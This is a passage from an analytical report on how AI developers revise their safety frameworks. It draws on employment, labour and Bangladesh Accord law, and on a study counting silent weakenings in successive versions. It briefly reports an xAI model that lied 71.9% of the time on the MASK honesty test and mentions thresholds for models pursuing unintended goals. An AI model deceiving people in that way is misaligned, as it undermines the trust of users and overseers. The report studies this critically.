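The California majority cited courts in Maryland, Utah, Virginia and Washington, among others, that let employers withdraw such promises unilaterally. George replied that most of these courts had relied on arguments about good policy, and that courts applying ordinary contract rules, such as those in Connecticut, Illinois and Wyoming, had sided with employees.

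Even in Arizona, an employer can weaken its promises if it gives workers something in return for their consent. It can also offer less to new recruits, or say clearly in its first handbook that it promises nothing. ITT did reserve the right to change its policies, but too late to bind workers who already had the seniority promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their frameworks as living documents and set out how they may amend them, so either company could argue that it never made a permanent promise.

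### Changing terms during negotiations with a union

Employers with a unionised workforce face a separate restriction under federal law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Katz et al* (1962) concerned a company that changed terms of employment it was negotiating with a union. Without consulting the union, the company granted many merit increases in October 1956 and January 1957, changed its sick-leave policy in March and introduced automatic wage increases in April.

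The company argued that the talks had already reached an impasse because the union was obstructing them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain, found that the company had acted before an impasse could have occurred. The Supreme Court agreed with the NLRB that the company had broken the law.

The rule protects the union's role in the decision, not the existing terms themselves. It applies whether a change makes workers better or worse off, and most of the changes here raised pay. Once talks reach a genuine impasse, an employer can generally impose its final offer, even if it is worse than the existing terms.

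Employers have sometimes defended changes made during negotiations by arguing that the changes continued their past practice. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023) describes two decisions that restricted this defence. One overruled a 2017 decision that had given employers more freedom to make such changes during talks on a first contract or after a contract had expired.

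The *Katz* rule covers only subjects on which the employer must bargain, mainly pay, hours and working conditions. If staff at an AI developer formed a union, the company might have to bargain over protection for employees who report safety problems, but probably not over the capability threshold for biological weapons. A developer could still adopt a similar rule by agreeing not to weaken a commitment until it had negotiated with a named outside body. That body could argue against the change before it took effect but could not veto it.

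### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands had been inspecting their suppliers voluntarily for years. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist network, in 2011 Gap had helped draft an agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh. In October 2012, Gap decided not to sign it and announced that it would rely on inspections it controlled.

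After the collapse, brands came under pressure to accept stronger commitments. At least 24 companies, including H&M, Primark, Tesco and Carrefour, had agreed to a binding contract by 14 May 2013, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety released* (2013). Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed on behalf of workers. Campaign groups could sign only as witnesses.

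Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), the brands agreed to fund a five-year programme, each contributing up to $500,000 a year. An independent safety inspector would examine their suppliers' factories and publish the findings. If the inspector required repairs, the brands had to make the factory carry them out on a fixed schedule, and stop buying from it if it persistently refused. They also had to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.

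A steering committee with equal numbers of union and company seats and a neutral chair from the ILO would first hear any dispute between signatories. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the company's home country could enforce the award. Because the Accord was a contract, no brand could loosen its own obligations before the five years were up. A factory worker could complain to the safety inspector, but only a signatory could start a dispute, so workers depended on the unions to do it.

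Some lawyers doubted this would work. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* argued that an arbitrator hearing an appeal might only be able to correct the committee's errors, and that the committee's own decisions might not be enforceable abroad. It predicted that the parties would "muddle through".

Two union federations began two arbitrations under the Bangladesh Accord, one in July 2016 and another in October, each against a global fashion brand. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear both claims, but it kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. Their settlements included more than $2.3 million for repairs, which the Accord would distribute among eligible factories, according to The Independent's *Bangladesh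 Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018).

The money shows that the unions' right to arbitrate had force. But the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, so the cases produced no ruling on how much a brand must do to get a factory repaired. Because of the secrecy, shoppers and investors also could not tell which companies the unions had accused.

Levine and Ambast (2021), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, note that the first Accord's arbitration clause did not address several key issues, so the parties had to agree on the rules and the legal seat of the arbitration. The second Accord, which took effect in May 2018, settled some of these issues by placing future cases in The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

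An International Accord replaced the Bangladesh agreement in 2021, and a separate Bangladesh Safety Agreement has set out the brands' obligations in Bangladesh since November 2023. The brands and unions have kept the binding contract model and extended it to Pakistan. But they gave up some of the inspectors' independence in Bangladesh. The RMG Sustainability Council now runs the inspections there, and factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so the inspectors answer partly to the businesses they inspect.

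According to the International Accord (2026), 300 brands had signed it by September 2026, the most for any version. They bought from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. But every agreement has had a fixed term, and a brand that wants weaker obligations can wait for the term to end. When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal in January 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not. IndustriALL called this "completely unacceptable" but could not make them sign.

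### Who could enforce a safety framework

A developer's employees have the claim closest to those in the handbook cases. Suppose a researcher turns down a better-paid job because a developer has promised to test every model for dangerous biological skills before release, and the developer then drops the test. She relied on the promise, and the developer gained from it by recruiting her. But the handbook cases concerned promises about the employees' own jobs, and a court might well decide that a promise to test models was never part of her employment contract. Her damages would also be hard to determine. If she worked in California or Michigan, the developer could in any case drop the promise after reasonable notice.

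A business customer could get stronger protection by negotiating its contract. A hospital chain whose contract required the developer to keep a particular safeguard for three years could sue if the developer removed it after one. Most customers accept the developer's standard terms and have little chance of getting such a clause.

Members of the public are in an even weaker position. A resident of a city where a terrorist might release an engineered virus has no contract with the developer and has probably never read its framework. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if a person reasonably relied on it and lost something by doing so. This resident would struggle to show that, because the framework didn't change anything she did. US law also lets outsiders enforce some contracts that the parties made for their benefit, but a document published on a developer's website is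 not a contract with anyone. If the virus made her ill, she might sue for her injuries, but that claim would come too late to restore the safeguard. Regulators and consumers may have claims over misleading statements, but those would not necessarily stop a developer from openly lowering a commitment for the future.

The Bangladesh Accord avoided this problem by giving enforcement rights to organisations that could use them. Several AI developers could likewise sign a contract with a safety nonprofit, letting it take any of them to arbitration for dropping a safeguard. The nonprofit would not need to show that dropping the safeguard had injured anyone, and no developer could amend the contract alone. But the developers would have to agree, and nobody has an obvious claim to represent the public as the unions represented garment workers. A nonprofit that depended on the developers for money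 or access to their models might also be reluctant to bring a case.

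## Studies that compare successive versions of the frameworks

Enforcing a rule against weakening requires comparing the new text with the old one. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) is the most thorough such comparison of safety frameworks. It found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them, and this finding is fairly solid. It also found that developers' own accounts of the revisions clearly identified only a little over a third of the material changes, but that figure depends on how vague an announcement can be and still count as disclosing a change.

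### Which revisions the study covers

Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that METR lists. Five of the developers have published only one version. Of the others, Anthropic has published nine, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each. That makes 19 revisions from one labelled version to the next.

The 43 also include Korean texts and nine files that a developer replaced without changing the version number. Most of these replacements only fixed typing errors or links, but one Meta file from March 2025 contained two material changes, one of which narrowed the range of models the framework covered.

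### Redlines, changelogs and narrative accounts

Suppose a developer lowers its requirement for a biology filter from blocking 99% of attempts to blocking 95%. A redline would show the 99 crossed out and the 95 beside it. A changelog, which lists individual changes, might record that the developer had lowered its filter standard. A narrative account, usually a blog post, might explain at length why strict safeguards had become impractical without mentioning the filter.

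A redline shows every edit, so the reader has to find the changed number among the punctuation fixes and work out whether it weakens the commitment. A changelog is quicker to read, but the developer chooses what to list and how to word it, and readers can't check it once the earlier text is gone. For example, the changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written for California's AI law, covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three.

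Five of the 19 revisions, all Anthropic's, came with a redline. Six had a changelog and four had a narrative account. The other four were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

### How the silent revision rate works

Zhu traced every commitment through twelve revisions: eight with a changelog or narrative account, and xAI's four. Zhu coded each commitment as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, or as an addition if it had no earlier counterpart. Relocated commitments survived only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. If a developer both strengthened and weakened a commitment, for instance by testing more often but for fewer dangers, Zhu coded it as weakened.

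For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would have learned from the developer's own account alone. The table applies the coding rules to the invented filter.

| What the developer says | Code | Does it count as silent? |
|---|---|---|
| "We lowered our filter standard from 99% to 95%" | Announced | No |
| "We relaxed our safeguards against biological misuse" | Announced | No |
| "We updated our safeguards against biological misuse" | Partly announced | Only under the strict reading |
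| "We refined our processes" | Silent | Yes |
| Nothing at all | No changelog | Left out of the rate |

The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

> Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Under the lenient rate, a developer gets credit for pointing readers to the right part of the document. Under the strict rate, the developer must also say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker.

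Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 contained 86 material changes. The company announced 28 of them, including the end of its promise to pause unilaterally. It partly announced another 31. For example, it gave a new timetable for its risk reports without saying that a fourfold increase in effective computing power would no longer trigger testing. It did not announce the other 27, such as the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

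The strict rate is (31 + 27) ÷ 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%. A reader of Anthropic's account, which ran to more than 14,000 words, would have learned clearly of only about a third of the changes.

### How much developers disclosed

The table gives Zhu's results for all twelve revisions. The "weakened" column includes commitments that the developer removed or relocated.

| Revision | Account | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
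|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Changelog | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
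| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Changelog | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

The eight revisions with an account of what changed contained 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient reading. The two readings differ on 134 changes, about a third of the total, where the developer mentioned the subject but didn't say how it had changed.

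These rates exclude xAI because it described none of its 88 material changes, which left no account to compare with them. The exclusion makes the industry look better, since counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

The rates also exclude Anthropic's redlined revisions, for which Zhu sets the rate at zero because a redline shows every change. To test this, Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's changelog and version history omitted one of these changes and described another vaguely. Anthropic did not state the direction of either change in writing, so even a reader of the redline would have had to work it out.

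The number of silent changes also depends on how finely the commitments are divided, because one sentence in a changelog may cover a whole section of a framework. Splitting that section into more commitments produces more silent changes. Zhu therefore repeated the count by section, treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

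Narrative accounts had a strict rate of 70% and changelogs 61%, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length, since accounts with more items tended to omit less. The evidence for this is weak. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items with their 2026 revisions, yet Microsoft's strict rate was 86% and Google DeepMind's was 48%, even though Microsoft had fewer changes to explain. The pattern almost disappears when the number of items is divided by the number of changes.

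The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to establish the law's effect, but there is no sign of an improvement.

### Why additions are counted apart

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. One recurring change was to remove a number, as when Google DeepMind dropped the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for automated AI research.

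Three revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened: Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, Meta's 2026 revision, and xAI's revision between August and December 2025. The xAI revision changed only four existing commitments, so it is weak evidence of the company's general direction.

The 75% figure excludes 173 added commitments because they have no earlier versions to compare them with. But adding a commitment usually extends a framework, and if every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened something would fall to about 48%. Meta's revision, which added 57 commitments and weakened 11, would then look like a large improvement.

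The 75% figure is more useful under a rule that protects each standard separately, like the American appliance law. Under a rule about the general level of protection, like the EU's clause on fixed-term work, a court would also have to consider the additions. It could not subtract one number from the other, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't replace a promise to stop training.

### Whether developers hide what they weaken

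Under the strict reading, developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), and 62% of additions. The share was higher for weakenings than for strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. The reverse was true in Anthropic's first revision.

Google DeepMind's revision to version 3.1 shows the pattern most clearly. It had the lowest strict rate of the eight, and the company clearly announced eight of its ten strengthenings but none of its six weakenings. In other revisions, the comparison rests on very few cases. Anthropic's version 3.0 counts among the seven because 77% of its weakenings were silent, compared with three of its four strengthenings (75%).

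The gap also nearly disappears under the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say clearly how they had changed the weakened commitment.

Zhu considers two explanations for the difference. Changelog writers may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments, but that would affect both additions and loosened commitments. Or organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, without claiming that anyone meant to mislead. That seems right, but the difference is weak evidence of concealment because it depends on vague wording.

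### How reliable the coding is

A system using Claude, Anthropic's language model, first coded 710 entries. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. The same model then repeated the coding three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing codes, and fresh copies of the model coded those entries again without seeing the earlier answers.

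Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether the developer had weakened the commitment, but much less on whether the developer had announced the change. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the two models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on announcements, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

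Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which determines the strict rate. The models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a change was completely silent, which determines the lenient rate. But the lenient rate fell from 53% before the re-examination to 30% after it, mainly because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. The share of weakenings also changed little, from 77% to 75%, which is a good reason to trust it more than the figures on disclosure.

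Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Using Claude raises a further problem, because Anthropic made both Claude and 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the disclosure rates. The results show no sign that Claude favoured its developer, since Anthropic's version 3.0 has the most weakenings in the table. Still, independent human coders, or models from several companies, would have settled the question.

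The coding rules also raise the share of weakenings by counting every mixed change as one, though the share is still 70% without those changes. A bigger limitation is that every change counts equally. Microsoft's move from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one weakening, and so does the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause. A developer that strengthened ten minor commitments and abandoned its most important one could therefore appear to have improved.

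Changes in a company's wording may also differ from changes in its practice. A developer may delete a promise to test monthly but keep doing so, or stop testing monthly without changing the promise. Zhu measured what developers promised and how they described changes to those promises, the information an anti-regression rule would need, but not how much testing they did.

### Scores, grades and a watchdog's log

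Other reviewers have mostly judged frameworks at a single point in time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework earned between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with less credit for commitments worded with "may" than for those worded with "will". Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

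The study assessed whether a framework described a practice, not how good the practice was, so a developer could score well with a threshold set far too high. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions only for xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the assessment. They listed seven changes, all of which lowered scores, and said that without explanations outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had learned something or weakened its promises. Zhu's fuller count of the same two revisions found 34 changes that weakened the frameworks and 17 that strengthened them. Both studies found that the revisions mostly weakened the frameworks, but the studies aren't fully independent, because Zhu used some of the SaferAI examples to calibrate the coding.

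A framework's total score can stay nearly the same even when parts of the framework are weakened. SaferAI's earlier round of scoring, in July 2025, also used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind scored 20% both in that round and after the revision in which Zhu found 17 weakenings. xAI fell only from 18% to 16%. Improvements elsewhere may have offset some of the losses, or the changes may have been too small to affect a rounded average of 65 scores.

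The same thing happened in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although in between it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which the reviewers criticised. The overall grade also covers subjects such as whistleblowing and current harms, so dropping one commitment has a limited effect on it.

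For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. The grades are averages of the judgments of seven experts, not all of whom graded every subject. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

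The Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This supports the general picture but doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's findings, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this part of its index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

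The index and Zhu's count differ most on Meta. Zhu found slightly more strengthenings than weakenings in Meta's revision, as well as the 57 additions, while the reviewers criticised Meta for retreating. Both can be right, because the count gives every change equal weight and reviewers can treat some changes as more important. For example, one of the 11 weakenings replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to release them once safeguards have reduced the risk, and a reviewer can give that more weight than dozens of new procedural promises.

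The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a log called Watchtower that covers whether companies follow their frameworks, which the text comparisons don't address. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher uses the log to describe companies that evaded, ignored or rewrote their rules. The log has no defined sample and depends on what the group notices, so it can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens. Companies also dispute some of the group's interpretations.

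The sources describe xAI's August 2025 revision differently. Gallagher treats it as the first reasonably complete version, because the February draft was mostly placeholders. Stelling and colleagues emphasise that xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may". Zhu records 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions, so both descriptions are partly right.

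The disagreement is partly about the baseline, since xAI had labelled the February document a draft. If a draft doesn't count as a promise, 18 of Zhu's 230 weakenings would be excluded. The overall share of weakenings would hardly change, at about 76%, because the strengthenings in those revisions would be excluded too.

xAI's August framework also said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu's comparison registers nothing at that point, because the text had not changed. It records a weakening only in June 2026, when xAI replaced the number with a general standard of acceptable risk.

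## What particular revisions changed and the reasons given

Anthropic built stronger filters against biological misuse because its framework required them, which is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does. But when Anthropic decided that it could not meet some later requirements on its own, it rewrote them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work, although their frameworks did not clearly require it.

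### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Existing models needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required stricter filters and better protection of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if models became too capable before the safeguards were ready.

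Version 2.0 loosened this commitment in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The 2025 versions still contained a narrower promise to pause training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

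Version 2.0 also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Rushed tests can underestimate how dangerous a model is, so the concern was reasonable, but missing a deadline by three days does not show that staff needed three more months.

In the first policy, Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, critics said it had broken this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise also covered tests to warn when a model was approaching ASL-4, which the current policy did not include. Anthropic later wrote that it had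 intentionally left the higher levels "largely undefined". The release complied with the policy then in force, but only because Anthropic had removed the deadline seven months earlier.

About a week before that release, on 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude other sophisticated insiders too. The standard may therefore have stopped covering an engineer who planned to copy and sell a model's weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision and marked it in a redline.

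Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later said that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should protect the weights even from technical employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. If that reading was correct, Anthropic lowered the requirement rather than delay the model.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause promise

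On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Version 2.2 had said that if a model needed stronger protection from theft, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The revision also removed a promise to delete a model's weights as a last resort.

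*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes other losses. Anthropic moved protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments out of its own commitments and into its recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. Anthropic lowered its promises about future safeguards but kept the ASL-3 protections it had already built.

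It also added a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that only its own staff use. Another new promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same.

In explaining the revision, Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, had not shown that they were dangerous either. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act, and governments had already been moving slowly. It also said that one company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had said that its own highest standard for protecting weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic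 could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

One requirement was close to taking effect when Anthropic revised the policy. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy had a threshold for models able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

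Although the timing looks convenient, a member of Anthropic's staff says colleagues had been discussing a similar rewrite since January 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed. Anthropic had also published a report on that model's potential for sabotage, which covered some of the same risks as an affirmative case would.

### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old policy was badly designed. A company can't know years in advance which actions will reduce risk, so a rigid promise may force it to do something useless or harmful. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. Strict consequences can also distort judgment, because if a company has to stop work when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits,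 without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts some of this. Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic made promises, benefited when people relied on them, and then broke them, which makes it harder for anyone to trust the next promise from Anthropic or another developer.

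There is good evidence that people took the policy as binding. In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, called this a lazy reading and pointed to the commitment in bold type on the policy's second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that he and others made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be.

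Williams and Freund worry less about the lost promise, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause. They also point out that the old policy had an escape clause, which made every commitment conditional in principle. But in 2023 that clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in October 2024 to cover ordinary competitors, but only when a rival was passing a threshold or about to. Mowshowitz notes that version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold before any rival does. The escape clause is therefore little evidence that the original promise was weak.

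Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a fairly positive one. They think it is better to admit that a promise won't hold than to leave it in place until it is tested, and they value the Risk Reports. Their criticisms are mostly practical. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and other companies may copy the weaker promises without the reports. Anthropic could also have made some binding promises that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

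Anthropic broke a promise that people had reasonably relied on, but the new policy may still be more useful than the old one.

It is less clear whether public goals will push Anthropic as hard as commitments did. Karnofsky expects the embarrassment of missing a goal to be enough. Mowshowitz thinks anger over broken promises enforced the old policy, and that missed goals will provoke less anger. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals in its safety roadmap, but these were only to launch some research projects and finish an internal report.

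The text that version 3.0 replaced seems to have had some effect. Anthropic says that it developed more accurate filters for biological and chemical weapons in order to comply with ASL-3, and Karnofsky agrees that the policy made many departments cooperate on them. Anthropic could build those filters without stopping training. Nobody found out whether the text could also have made it stop, because Anthropic removed that promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

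### Four small revisions after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, each time with a redline.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
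| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Came with a further change to the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 3.2 clearly strengthened oversight, because the trustees no longer have to wait for the company to arrange a review. Version 3.1 is harder to judge. Anthropic said its two main edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but Zhu coded four of its five material changes as weakenings and the fifth as an addition.

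With a small edit, Anthropic clarified that the threshold was higher than some readers had thought. They thought a model would cross it by doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic said it meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so a model could make every researcher twice as productive without doubling the rate of progress.

By July, Anthropic had changed this threshold again. The changelog of its separate compliance document records an update to match version 3.4, but not whether the new threshold is higher or lower. Readers have to go through the redlines to find out how the threshold has moved since February.

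### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI added its competitor clause in its April 2025 revision. Anthropic already had a version of the clause, and Google DeepMind added a related one five months later. The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

| Framework | When it applies | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
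| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while making the case for US regulation |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its safeguards, but announce this and stay more protective than the rival |
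| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | The company is deciding whether to deploy a model | Consider how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | From the start | Begin with fewer safeguards, and add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

In less than three years, an emergency exception became part of the normal policy. OpenAI's clause is one of the stricter ones. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which should prevent two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. But the clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the practices of the least careful company that can build a comparable model. OpenAI must confirm the facts first, which would be difficult because outsiders rarely know exactly how a rival protects its systems.

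OpenAI listed the competitor clause among its changes, but Zhu found no mention of the change to outside access in the company's announcement or in any of the twelve items in its changelog. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". In the second, it kept only the discretion to use outside evaluators. A government laboratory asking to test a new model in 2025 would therefore have depended on OpenAI's goodwill, without the promise of access it could have cited a year earlier.

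The changelog also did not mention a new footnote about models that OpenAI makes by compressing or adapting an existing one. If the original model was below the "High" threshold, models derived from it ordinarily need no additional safeguards. This avoids repeated work when a company turns a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, but it is riskier for fine-tuning, because further training can give a model skills that the original lacked.

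In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI emphasised what it had added, including new Safeguards Reports, in which staff explain how they designed a model's protections and checked that they work. Goldman and Kahn (2025) instead led their press report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, with the fact that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

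### The missing "2x" at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because such a model could help produce more dangerous models faster than people can make them safe. In September 2025, version 3.0 of its framework reworded this threshold.

The revision changed "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" to "Has been used to accelerate AI development". It also changed the description of progress from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from ...".

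Zhu emphasises the loss of the "2x", which was only an example but gave readers a rough idea of what "substantially" meant. Without it, the company could more easily say that an 80% speed-up in research was not enough.

The other two edits may matter more. "Historical rates" is a vaguer baseline than 2020 to 2024. If AI speeds up research a little every year, someone could compare each year with the previous few and never find a substantial acceleration. A fixed baseline prevents this, and Anthropic's threshold still has one.

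Removing "can or" also changes when the company has to act. If tests showed that a new model could double the pace of research, the old wording would have put it over the threshold even if nobody had used it for that yet. Under the new wording, the model apparently crosses the threshold only after research has accelerated, when a warning is much less useful.

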